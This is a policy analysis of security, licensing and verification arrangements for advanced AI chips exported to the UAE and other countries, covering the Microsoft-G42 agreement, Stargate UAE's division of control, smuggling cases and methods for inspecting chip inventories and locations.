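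The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA), which, despite its name, is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. The American and Emirati governments were closely consulted on the text, but Raimondo confirmed that they had not signed their own accord. According to Microsoft, the IGAA requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards in cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and "know your customer" checks of who is renting the machines.

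The New York Times reported that G42 had to stop using Huawei telecommunications equipment, could not use Microsoft's technology for surveillance, and needed permission before sharing it with other governments or militaries. Microsoft can audit how G42 uses the technology. In Reuters' *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, Microsoft executives said G42 must also keep Chinese firms from using the technology to train AI models.

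The ban on surveillance may be the hardest of these to audit. G42's controlling shareholder is the UAE's national security adviser, and the public does not know how the contract defines surveillance. The partnership also includes a "sovereign cloud" for Emirati public agencies. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it encrypts data there so that foreign governments could not read it even if they obtained it. If Microsoft can't read the data either, its auditors would have to rely on account records and what customers tell them.

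If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft could take the private arbitrators' award to courts in other countries where G42 has property, since most countries have agreed to enforce such awards under the 1958 New York Convention. Microsoft told Reuters that it could seize assets in many countries without going through the Emirati legal system. That is valuable because G42's chairman is the brother of the Emirati president. However, an award could only compensate Microsoft for a stolen model, not stop the thief from using it.

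### Why a company contract carried public aims

Microsoft and G42 could agree by contract on AI model exports and customer checks without waiting for US law. In the spring of 2024, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to the UAE, but no rule restricted the export of AI models, and a proposed federal rule on customer checks was not yet in force. The companies also agreed that G42 would comply with US regulations as these changed. Smith told Reuters that he expected a general system of regulation or export controls to follow and to apply to other companies too.

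The arrangement also put an American company, Microsoft, between G42 and the technology. Smith told The New York Times that the US government wanted "a trusted US company" to guard the technology. But the month before, a US government review board had sharply criticized Microsoft over a breach in which Chinese hackers obtained data from senior American officials.

A more basic weakness of relying on a contract is that normally only the parties can enforce it. Microsoft owns part of G42, has a seat on its board and sells it cloud services, so penalizing G42 would mean penalizing its own investment and a customer. If Microsoft fell short of its own obligations, G42 would be the party entitled to complain. Microsoft has a strong reason to avoid a scandal in Washington, where it needs goodwill for much more than this partnership. But it might be able to protect its reputation by settling a breach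 quietly, and arbitration is usually private.

Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that the executive branch had still not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses and changed the draft in response. This does not necessarily contradict McCaul, whose complaint was about the administration.

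Microsoft and G42 have never published the IGAA. They also have not made public the size of the penalties, how often Microsoft audits G42, what the audits have found, or whether Microsoft has ever imposed a penalty. It is also unclear how long the agreement lasts and whether the companies can change or end it without asking either government. The descriptions above come mostly from the people who negotiated the deal, who had good reason to stress its strictest terms.

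### Microsoft's chip licenses

Raimondo said the IGAA did not authorize the transfer of AI models or processors, so Microsoft had to apply to BIS separately for an export license. In September 2024, the Biden administration approved chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE, according to one source in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*. The license restricted who could enter the site and which customers could train models there.

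Microsoft gave its first detailed figures in November 2025. Licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country, in a mix of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, to be shipped as GB300s.

These figures measure computing power in units of one A100, a chip released in 2020, so they are not chip counts. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 does roughly three times as many calculations a second as an A100 at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI, and each processor in a GB300 system does roughly eight times as many. On that basis, the September 2025 approval for 60,400 A100-equivalents would cover about 7,500 GB300 processors. Microsoft did not publish its conversion, and the result changes with the number format, so this is a rough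 estimate. To check a delivery, an inspector at the site would need the actual number of processors and their serial numbers.

Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025) reported that the new license would nearly triple Microsoft's computing power in the UAE. If Microsoft's earlier total there was only 21,500, the license would nearly quadruple it to 81,900, because the new chips are nearly three times the old total and are added to it.

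Microsoft's licensed total was still well short of what the partners had planned. Executives told the CSIS researchers in late 2024 that G42 and Khazna were building three data centers for Microsoft, with room for about 80,000 to 90,000 H100s in total. A year later, Microsoft's licensed total was equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. Smith said the company had been about to run out of capacity in the UAE when the approval came. Since July 2026 Microsoft has needed no license for these chips, so BIS no longer limits how many it can bring in.

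### Inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 relies on the RTE for American chips in its own data centers. It calls the RTE a "gold standard" and says both governments guided its development. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) gives the fullest public description of the individual safeguards, drawing on both the company and Semafor's earlier reporting.

The first safeguard is the choice of suppliers. Semafor reported that G42 built its UAE data centers from the ground up with hardware made only by Western nations, to avoid Chinese backdoors. "Western" presumably describes the companies that sell the equipment rather than where every part is made, since Nvidia has its most advanced chips made in Taiwan. Choosing suppliers this way removes one likely source of tampering, but Western equipment can have security flaws too.

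G42 also keeps the computing equipment physically separate from the building's other systems, including cameras and cooling. Security cameras and cooling controllers often run old software that nobody updates. If they shared a network with the servers, an attacker could break into a camera and use it to reach the servers. Separation prevents this, but it doesn't protect the cooling system itself. An attacker who shut down the cooling could still force the servers to stop.

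G42 encrypts data with products that meet FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption hardware and software. Civilian agencies have used the same standard for years, although Semafor calls G42's encryption "military-level", and the government has since introduced a successor, FIPS 140-3. Such encryption protects data on a stolen drive or in an intercepted message, but it gives less protection against an administrator who already has the keys.

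G42 screens workers, visitors and customers, and limits who can enter the building and who can log in. It also separates regulated technology from the rest of its operations, so that someone cleared for an ordinary server doesn't automatically get access to one with controlled chips.

G42 logs activity throughout its facilities and watches for anomalies as they happen, including changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a very large model. Load is a sensible thing to watch because such a training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, whereas a chatbot's load rises and falls during the day as people use it. But load alone does not reveal who the customer is, and the records help an outside authority only if G42 hands them over. G42 has also announced plans to track the location and use of its chips continuously.

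Finally, G42 says its controls are aligned with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of more than a thousand security and privacy measures. Organizations select measures from the catalog according to their risks, so an aligned organization may have adopted many of them or few. Documents that G42 showed the CSIS researchers in 2024 listed over 100 measures from the catalog that it had adopted voluntarily. FedRAMP High, the benchmark for the unenforced Diffusion Rule standard, includes roughly 400. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because G42 listed its license duties and ordinary security policies separately. Still, "aligned with" is a weaker claim than certification by an outside assessor.

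The same documents are a rare source on what BIS required at the time. G42's license duties included inspections, keeping records, monitoring computer security and notifying BIS if it failed to comply. These duties seem to have lapsed for G42 in July 2026 under the general rule on license conditions.

### Who has checked?

Very little of this account comes from people without a stake in it. Microsoft saw the Huawei equipment removed, but it was already an investor or about to become one. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) describes the RTE as validated by the US government and cited by BIS as a model for future license conditions. The consultants disclose that they helped design the RTE while at another firm, and they recommend a permanent role for outside security consultants, a service they sell. They also cite the AI models G42 has built as evidence that its approach works.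 A good Arabic language model shows that the controls didn't stop G42 from doing useful work, but it isn't evidence that they would prevent theft.

The best independent account comes from CSIS researchers, who toured one 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. They found the security claims plausible but could not fully verify them. The UAE government paid for the travel of some members of the delegation, but not those from RAND, and had no say in the resulting paper. CSIS also cited a Semafor report that US Defense Department contractors audit the Microsoft-operated sites for weaknesses China could exploit. These audits would be the most valuable check if the auditors have full access, but their findings are not public.

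American officials, who have presumably seen more than anyone else, approved chips for G42 under two administrations. Their approval is some evidence that G42's security is adequate, but it is weaker evidence because both administrations also wanted to draw the UAE away from China.

### What the contract adds without a license

The IGAA matters more now than when BIS could set its own conditions, because it may be the only binding source of some of G42's duties. For example, the Emirati armed forces no longer need a license for advanced AI chips, but if the agreement still stands as reported in 2024, its clause on militaries requires G42 to get permission before sharing Microsoft's technology with them.

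The protection probably doesn't extend much beyond Microsoft's technology. Public descriptions of the audit right and the customer checks refer to Microsoft's products and services, and the 2024 announcement refers to the two companies' "joint international infrastructure". Chips that G42 buys directly from Nvidia for another partner, such as OpenAI, may fall outside the agreement. G42 has said that the RTE will govern those chips, but a company can relax its own security program unless it has promised a customer or a government not to.

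G42's promise to follow US regulations as they change can loosen the agreement as well as tighten it, because a clause that only requires compliance with current law requires less when BIS drops a rule. In 2024 the promise seemed likely to tighten the agreement automatically, since Smith and others expected more rules. The separate commitment to meet or exceed US standards may weaken less when rules are dropped, depending on which standards the text names.

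Microsoft also has one less reason to be strict, because it no longer needs a license each time it wants more chips. When it did, a serious lapse at G42 could have endangered the next shipment. BIS could still take either company off the approved list. Microsoft could reassure outsiders by publishing the IGAA with the commercial terms blacked out, or at least a summary of its auditors' findings.

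## Who runs Stargate UAE and the other overseas campuses?

Microsoft's contract with G42 probably doesn't cover Stargate UAE, the largest American project in the country. G42 is building this 1-gigawatt cluster of AI servers for OpenAI and Oracle on the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus. In May 2025 the partners announced that the cluster would be "built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle" (SoftBank Group, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). An American operator was supposed to make it acceptable to put so many chips abroad. But the partners have not published the contracts that would show how much OpenAI and Oracle will control.

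### What an operator controls

If a server in the cluster failed, an Oracle engineer in Texas might notice the fault, move the work to other machines and order a repair. A technician in Abu Dhabi, perhaps employed by a G42 company, would then pull the server out of its rack. Both would be helping to run the site, and each could do harm that the other couldn't. The engineer could copy a customer's files from Texas, and the technician could steal a disk.

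"US-operated" can therefore mean several things. The table separates six kinds of control and gives the likely holder of each at Stargate UAE.

| Layer | What the holder can do | Who holds it at Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Close the campus gates or cut the electricity | Emirati parties; the land title and power contract are not public |
| Building | Control the doors, cameras and cooling | G42 is paying for construction and its subsidiary Khazna is the developer; the lease is not public |
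| Chips | Keep, move or sell them when a contract ends | Probably G42, but no partner has confirmed it |
| Server administration | Install software, read logs, copy data | OpenAI and Oracle; how they divide the work is not public |
| Customer accounts | Admit, refuse or cut off users | OpenAI for its own products; not public for customers who rent servers directly |
| Encryption keys | Read stored data and model weights | Not public |

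The most important uncertainty is who owns the chips. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, lists G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user. It also notes that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. If Oracle owns the chips, G42 is mainly a landlord, but if G42 owns them, it would have a claim to some of the world's best AI hardware if the partnership ended.

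The published prices suggest, but don't establish, that the chips cost more than the buildings. G42 is funding the construction, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The Reuters report in The Straits Times put the whole 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion, while a paid press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), puts it at up to $10 billion. The lower figure can't include all the chips. A Reuters story in Business Recorder valued 35,000 of them at about $1 billion, so the 500,000 or so that fill a gigawatt would cost around $14 billion.

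Oracle and OpenAI probably divide the operator's work much as they do in the United States. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data center, Oracle supplies and runs the servers, and OpenAI uses them. Under the same arrangement in Abu Dhabi, Oracle's staff would have the administrator passwords, and OpenAI's would decide which AI models run there. Cisco is to contribute "zero-trust" security, a network design in which every person and device must prove its identity for each connection, even from inside the building. This would make it harder for a technician with a laptop to reach a server. The partners haven't announced who will write the list of who may connect to what.

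Someone who uses ChatGPT has an account with OpenAI and can only send it requests. An organization that rents a block of servers can run its own software on them, including software to train a model, so approving those rentals is a more sensitive job than managing ChatGPT accounts. When the campus was unveiled, the U.S. Department of Commerce said the campus's computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The department did not name the other approved providers or explain who would approve them. G42's cloud company, Core42, could be one of those providers.

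An American operator could prevent a landlord from reading the disks by keeping the encryption keys in the United States. If the keys were in Abu Dhabi and local staff controlled them, the operator's nationality would do much less to protect the data.

OpenAI and Oracle's role is limited to Stargate UAE, a fifth of the planned campus. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Each company that joins could agree on a different division of control with G42, so an assurance about one building would not automatically apply to the others.

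### The bargain of May 2025

The campus is based on the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework the two governments announced during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both governments promised to improve checks on who uses the computing power.

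Fortune reported that month that a deal under discussion would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and four-fifths to American companies building data centers in the country. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that one gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. The reported quota would thus fill about a gigawatt a year, enough to fill the full campus in five years. G42's share would fill about 200 megawatts a year, the size of Stargate UAE's first phase.

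A cap on the number of chips allows more computing power over time, because each generation of chips is more powerful than the last. The House Select Committee on China (2025), which had earlier raised the idea of blacklisting G42, made this objection in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It wanted agreements to limit total computing power instead, and asked for strict security standards at overseas data centers.

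The White House said at the time that, in return for the chips, the UAE would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites as half of the deal. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, listed data centers, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals among the UAE's American investments.

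Matching investment helps keep the UAE from gaining on the United States in total capacity, but it doesn't make the Abu Dhabi site safer or determine where companies train their best models. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mike Rounds raised the concern about where companies train in a letter to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in the summer of 2025, while the administration was still planning to replace the Diffusion Rule. They asked that the new rule encourage companies to keep most of the computing power they use to train frontier models in the United States. A campus in Abu Dhabi used only for training and an equally large one in Texas used only for chatbots would satisfy the matching promise without meeting the senators' request.

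Lutnick gave the clearest public version of the operator condition on June 4, 2025. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly to Allow AI Chip Exports to Allies* (2025), he said allies could have the chips if approved American cloud and data center operators ran them. *US to provide AI chips to allies with oversight, Commerce's Lutnick says* (Dress, 2025) reports instead that American operators would need to have "oversight". A company with oversight might only receive reports from whoever runs the servers and holds the passwords. The administration never issued a rule specifying which arrangement it required.

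Officials agreed on the campus before they agreed on its security. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that in June 2025 officials still hadn't decided which conditions to attach to the chips or how to enforce the deal. Construction went ahead anyway, which probably weakened Washington's bargaining position a little, since a half-finished building with American tenants creates pressure to approve the chips for it.

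### From approvals to a working site

Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had licensed shipments of Nvidia chips to American companies in the UAE but had not yet approved any for G42. This was consistent with Lutnick's formula.

The next approvals didn't obviously require an American operator. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Neither buyer is American, though the unpublished security conditions may have required an American operator. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to give Bloomberg's reporter details. The Middle East Institute's memo urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center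 operators would know what standard to build to. Publication would also have let outsiders check whether Lutnick's condition still applied.

The word "equivalent" made the limit tighter than a simple chip count. If Nvidia released a processor twice as powerful as the GB300, G42 could presumably buy only half as many. The House committee had asked for a similar limit.

The 35,000 chips approved for G42 would use about a third of the first phase's power. The press release on IT Business Net cites an estimate that a cabinet of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, G42's chips would need about 68 megawatts and 100,000 chips would need about 195, which is why the partners describe the first phase as 200 megawatts. The other chips required later licenses or licenses held by an American partner until the July 2026 rule let G42, Oracle and OpenAI import chips without a license. That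 rule sets no annual ceiling and does not reserve four-fifths of the chips for American companies.

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the first 200 megawatts were running. OpenAI's original announcement promised them for 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Emirati fund Mubadala, said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, as quoted in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). He also said more than 5,000 workers were on the site. By June the target had slipped to "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). That was still within OpenAI's original schedule. In late October G42 still had not named a date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

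Epoch AI's entry for the site, updated on November 23, 2026, listed it as under construction with no working capacity. Epoch AI projected that two buildings would be operational by December 1. But its newest high-resolution satellite image was a year old, and it based the date partly on a comparison with a similar Emirati data center in Ajman that was more than a year late. A rise in Epoch AI's figure for Abu Dhabi to 200 megawatts this month would not by itself mean that anyone had seen the servers working.

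The rest of the cluster will take longer. According to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), G42 expected to finish all five phases in about three years, which would mean late 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, although its image showed no clear sign of work on a third building. G42 told Reuters in September 2026 that work was progressing as planned, even as officials considered spreading the later phases across the country after the Iranian attacks. The division of control between G42, Oracle and OpenAI is still a plan, and the companies have not yet shown publicly how it works with real customers using the machines.

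### Saudi Arabia still needs permission

Humain received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025, but unlike G42, it still needs a license for each purchase beyond that allowance. The requirement depends on where the chips go, so an American company needs a license to install chips in Riyadh that it can install in Abu Dhabi without one.

BIS has a lot of leverage in Saudi Arabia because Humain wants far more chips than its first license allowed. On the day of the approval, the company said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Business Recorder. The license covers about 6% of that number. Humain and Elon Musk's xAI also plan a 500-megawatt data center, which would hold about 250,000 chips at the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to power. Humain's overall plans exceed 6 gigawatts, and it says they are on schedule despite the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات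 الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. At the time, the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for its data centers.

A company that will need many more licenses has a strong reason to comply with the terms of its first one. G42 had that reason until July 2026. Apart from the April 2027 deadline, BIS can now put pressure on G42 only by revoking an approval it already has, which is harder for a government to do to a friendly country than holding back the next shipment.

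Humain and G42 face different licensing requirements, and the difference has little to do with who operates the servers. The chips for Humain's projects need licenses whether Amazon or Humain runs the servers. In Abu Dhabi, chips would not need licenses for OpenAI's cluster or for one that G42 ran entirely by itself.

### Norway and Malaysia

Outside the Gulf, a site's conditions depend even less on its sensitivity. BIS enforces the chip license requirement only for certain country groups and for unlisted recipients in the UAE, so most buyers elsewhere need no license, and therefore have no license conditions to meet, unless they have a parent company in a country such as China.

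Norway, a U.S. ally, is in country group A:5, so Stargate Norway did not need an American operator to get its chips. Under the plan its partners announced in July 2025, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would each own half of the 230-megawatt data center near Narvik. They planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, as many as in the first phase of Stargate UAE. OpenAI would be a customer.

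OpenAI could in principle train its most advanced model at such a site without BIS requiring any guards, background checks or chip counts. Washington has good reasons to trust Norway, a NATO ally with independent courts and no large AI partnership with China. But the model's weights would be just as valuable to a thief if they were stolen in Narvik as in Abu Dhabi. The case for lighter rules depends on the main danger coming from the host government or its friends. A trustworthy host government offers little protection against a foreign intelligence service that bribes a technician.

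Malaysia is a harder case, given the alleged smuggling and the Chinese cloud rentals in Southeast Asia. It isn't in A:5, but it also isn't in any of the groups for which BIS enforces the requirement. The Malaysian company YTL is developing a data center park in Johor, near Singapore, with a planned capacity of 500 megawatts. YTL announced in 2024 that it would install and manage Nvidia's GB200 systems there itself. A Malaysian company can thus own the land, the building and the chips, and run the servers, without a US license, while an American cloud company doing the same in Riyadh would need one.

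BIS has tried to address Malaysia's risks with its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' subsidiaries and its November 2026 rule on remote access. Alper (2026), in *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump*, reported that two Democratic senators wanted Lutnick to testify about chips that such subsidiaries might already have received. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permits for sending American AI chips onward. These measures address smuggling and barred customers, but they set no standard for guards, staff vetting or protecting model weights at a Malaysian site whose customers are all legitimate.

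Country groups, which were a quick way to decide which buyers BIS should look at, are a poor guide to how well a data center needs to be protected. That depends much more on what is stored there and who wants it. A standard based on the model or the number of chips would treat Narvik, Johor and Abu Dhabi more consistently. The unenforced Diffusion Rule partly took this approach.

### How much does an American operator add?

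The best argument for an American operator is that US authorities have more legal power over it. Oracle and OpenAI have their headquarters, executives and most of their property in the United States. Congress can summon their leaders, prosecutors can charge them, and American courts can order the companies to hand over records kept abroad. If Oracle administers the servers in Abu Dhabi, US investigators can ask it directly who logged in last March. If G42 ran the cluster, they would probably need cooperation from G42 or the Emirati government to find out.

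The operator's experience also affects security. A company that already runs many large data centers knows what normal use looks like and has staff who respond to attacks. It can also compare a new customer's behavior across countries, and it has more data for this than a newer operator would. If it catches a front company renting servers in Virginia, it can close the same customer's account in Abu Dhabi within minutes.

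Still, American companies don't automatically turn away the customers that Washington worries about. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States, which the rules at the time allowed. An American operator is useful because the US government can make it follow rules, so it is less useful where few rules apply, as in the UAE since July 2026.

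The operator also depends on its hosts for resources it can't bring from home, including electricity. The first phase would draw about 236 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads, according to an estimate in the IT Business Net release. Over a year at full load, that comes to 2.1 terawatt-hours, compared with about 3 for all the UAE's data centers in 2025. The whole campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Only the local grid and power companies can realistically supply that much. Backup generators can keep a data center running through an outage, but not through a months-long dispute with the utility.

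The site will need local workers too, for repairs, cooling, cleaning and security. OpenAI and Oracle can insist on vetting them, if their contracts allow it, but Emirati authorities decide who gets a visa and can question anyone in the country. They have no such power over an administrator in Texas, so it would make sense to do as much of the sensitive work as possible from there.

Oracle also has a landlord in Abilene, but an American court would settle any dispute between them over who could enter the building. In Abu Dhabi, the landlord's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. His government is also a customer, and Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced AI models. If an Emirati agency misused the servers, OpenAI would have to confront its landlord, a large customer and, if the reported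 funding talks succeed, an investor at the same time.

An American operator therefore protects best in everyday cases, such as a suspicious customer, a stolen password or a request for records. In a serious dispute with the host, the operator could close accounts, erase its encryption keys and stop maintaining the software. That would make the cluster hard to use for a while, but G42 would still have the building and probably the chips.

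## How can anyone check that the chips stay where they were sent?

When Donald Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, critics worried that its chips would end up in China. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily address this. He argued that AI hardware is so large that it is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. If he is right, inspectors could verify the agreement mostly by counting the server racks.

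Some kinds of theft would be easy to detect. A rack of 72 GB300 chips weighs more than a ton and can't run without the building's liquid cooling. The 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill about 486 racks, and an inspector could walk past all of them in an afternoon. Removing five racks would leave an obvious gap.

But a thief doesn't have to take a whole rack. The chips sit in flat trays of four, and two people could carry a tray to a car. Chips also spend time outside the rack, in factories, cargo planes, storerooms and repair shops.

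### From the factory to the scrap dealer

Nvidia sells most of its chips to manufacturers that build them into servers for data centers and cloud companies. Nvidia therefore knows which manufacturer bought a chip, but not necessarily who ended up with it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smuggling happened further down the supply chain, and that the end users are "not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

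A manufacturer that ships a server must check the buyer and keep records of the sale for five years. If the server leaves from an American port, the exporter also files an electronic declaration of what it is sending and to whom. BIS estimates in the Federal Register that one filing takes three minutes. The declaration lists quantities and values but not each chip's serial number. A server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi needs no American declaration, although US export rules still cover it.

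The main danger at this stage is that the paperwork names a false recipient. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in Hussain's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (2026), US authorities have secretly placed location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. Hussain proposes making trackers an open part of the US-UAE agreement. A tracker in a crate shows where the crate went, but not where the servers go after someone unpacks them.

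At the destination, warehouse staff sign for the delivery and should scan each serial number against the packing list. A dishonest recipient can sign for servers that never came. The operator then records each server's serial number and location in an inventory. After technicians install a server and switch it on, the operator's software reads the chips' identities electronically, which is better evidence than a label on a box. Before installation, servers may sit in boxes for weeks without this electronic check, and spare parts can stay in storage for years.

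Repairs make it harder to tell from an inventory whether chips have been diverted. If 2% of 35,000 chips failed in a year, 700 would leave the building for legitimate reasons. An employee could mark a working chip as faulty and sell it, and it would look like another repair return. To catch this, an auditor has to compare the operator's list of returned chips with the manufacturer's list of chips received.

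After several years, the operator replaces the chips and sells or scraps them. Old chips are still subject to export rules and still have buyers. BIS has been willing to consider licenses for selling Nvidia's H200, a 2024 product, to customers in China only since January 2026 (BIS, 2026). A scrap dealer could issue a certificate of destruction and then resell the chips, and the paperwork would still be complete. Microsoft's A100s will probably be among the first chips in the UAE to be retired.

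Almost all of these records belong to the companies. The unenforced Diffusion Rule would have given BIS some of them, but BIS formally removed most of the rule from the code in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

### How smugglers have moved servers

The smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the servers' size is a smaller obstacle than Sacks thought. Smugglers do not need to hide a server if they can describe it as an ordinary delivery. Prosecutors allege that this happened in the California case of October 2026. The 27 servers in one order in that case would fit in a single truck.

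In a larger case in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, citing NBC. At the Californian price of about $280,000 each, that sum would buy nearly 9,000 servers. If the allegations are true, smugglers moved enough hardware to fill a large data center.

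Even heavier equipment has reached China without permission. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of machines for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments in 2021 and 2022. According to BIS, it had sent ion implanters, which are much bigger than a server rack, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a blacklisted Chinese customer. Applied Materials owned the machines, which were worth about $126 million, and shipped them itself, so nobody had to smuggle them past a guard.

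The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard it can be to reconstruct a chain of custody afterwards. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped supplying the company the next month. House members questioned Huang for 11 hours on December 1, 2026. According to the Republican majority's summary, he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how it had vetted the company, though Nvidia presumably has the sales figures. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. In his prepared statement, Huang had said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any.

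None of these accounts describes a diversion from an American-operated data center in the Gulf. That supports Sacks only weakly, because the Californian purchases took place in 2023 and 2024, when there were few such sites to steal from, and the first large shipments to G42 came much later. Smugglers may also have had no reason to target guarded buildings while they could set up a front company.

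The value of an outside check depends heavily on whether the owner is honest. An honest owner would lose about $10 million if 350 chips went missing, at the price reported for G42's allotment, and would want to find them more than any inspector would. If the owner is helping the smugglers, it controls the doors and the inventory and provides the explanations, so an outside check is only useful if it doesn't rely on the owner's word.

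### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose that 1% of G42's 35,000 chips are missing, which is 350 chips or nearly five racks. The inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that *n* checks all do so is 0.99 to the power *n*. After about 300 checks this falls below 5%, which gives the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

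If only 0.1% of the chips are missing, which is 35 chips or nine trays, the inspector needs about 2,900 checks for the same 95% chance of noticing. With 300 checks, the chance is about 26%. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the missing share. At two minutes each, 300 checks take ten hours, and 2,900 take one person about two and a half weeks.

The number of checks an inspector needs depends on the share of chips missing, so a fixed number of stolen chips gets harder to find as a site grows. If the Abu Dhabi campus eventually held 2.5 million chips, an inspector would need about 21,000 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing that 350 were gone. Those checks would take about 700 hours, whereas 300 checks would reveal the same theft at the smaller site.

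The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses at random from a complete list and that the choice surprises the owner. A dishonest owner would try to break both assumptions. The list should therefore come from the companies that sold the servers, because an owner who supplies it can leave off the missing chips. The choice has to be a surprise because an owner with a week's notice could borrow chips from another building and return them after the visit.

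The other assumption is that nobody can fake a serial number. A label is easy to copy onto an empty case, and counting racks would not reveal that the case was empty. For a safer check, the manufacturer can store a secret key in each chip, and the inspector can send the chip a new random number to sign with that key. Only the real chip can produce the right signature, unless someone has extracted the key.

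Even a perfect count can't detect a barred customer who rents the chips over the network.

### Measuring distance with a clock

A signed answer can also show roughly where a chip is, without a visit. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted server in Abu Dhabi sends a chip a random number and gets the signed answer back after 2 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 400 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. Someone who had moved the chip could delay the answer but not speed it up. An answer from the nearest part of China, about 2,400 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, would take at least 24 milliseconds through fiber.

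This method works well for identifying which country a chip is in, but poorly for identifying the building. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, and each extra millisecond widens the possible distance by 100 kilometers. The 2-millisecond answer could come from a chip in G42's data center or from one in a warehouse in Dubai, about 120 kilometers away. Putting the trusted server inside the data center would narrow the range to a few kilometers, but someone would then have to protect the server too, since smugglers who took it along with the chips would still get fast answers.

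A chip that doesn't respond is a harder problem. It may be broken, switched off, in storage or already in China, and only someone on site can find out which. Some operators may also refuse to let an outside server contact their most sensitive machines, because an attacker could use any extra network connection. Measuring delay is therefore mostly useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

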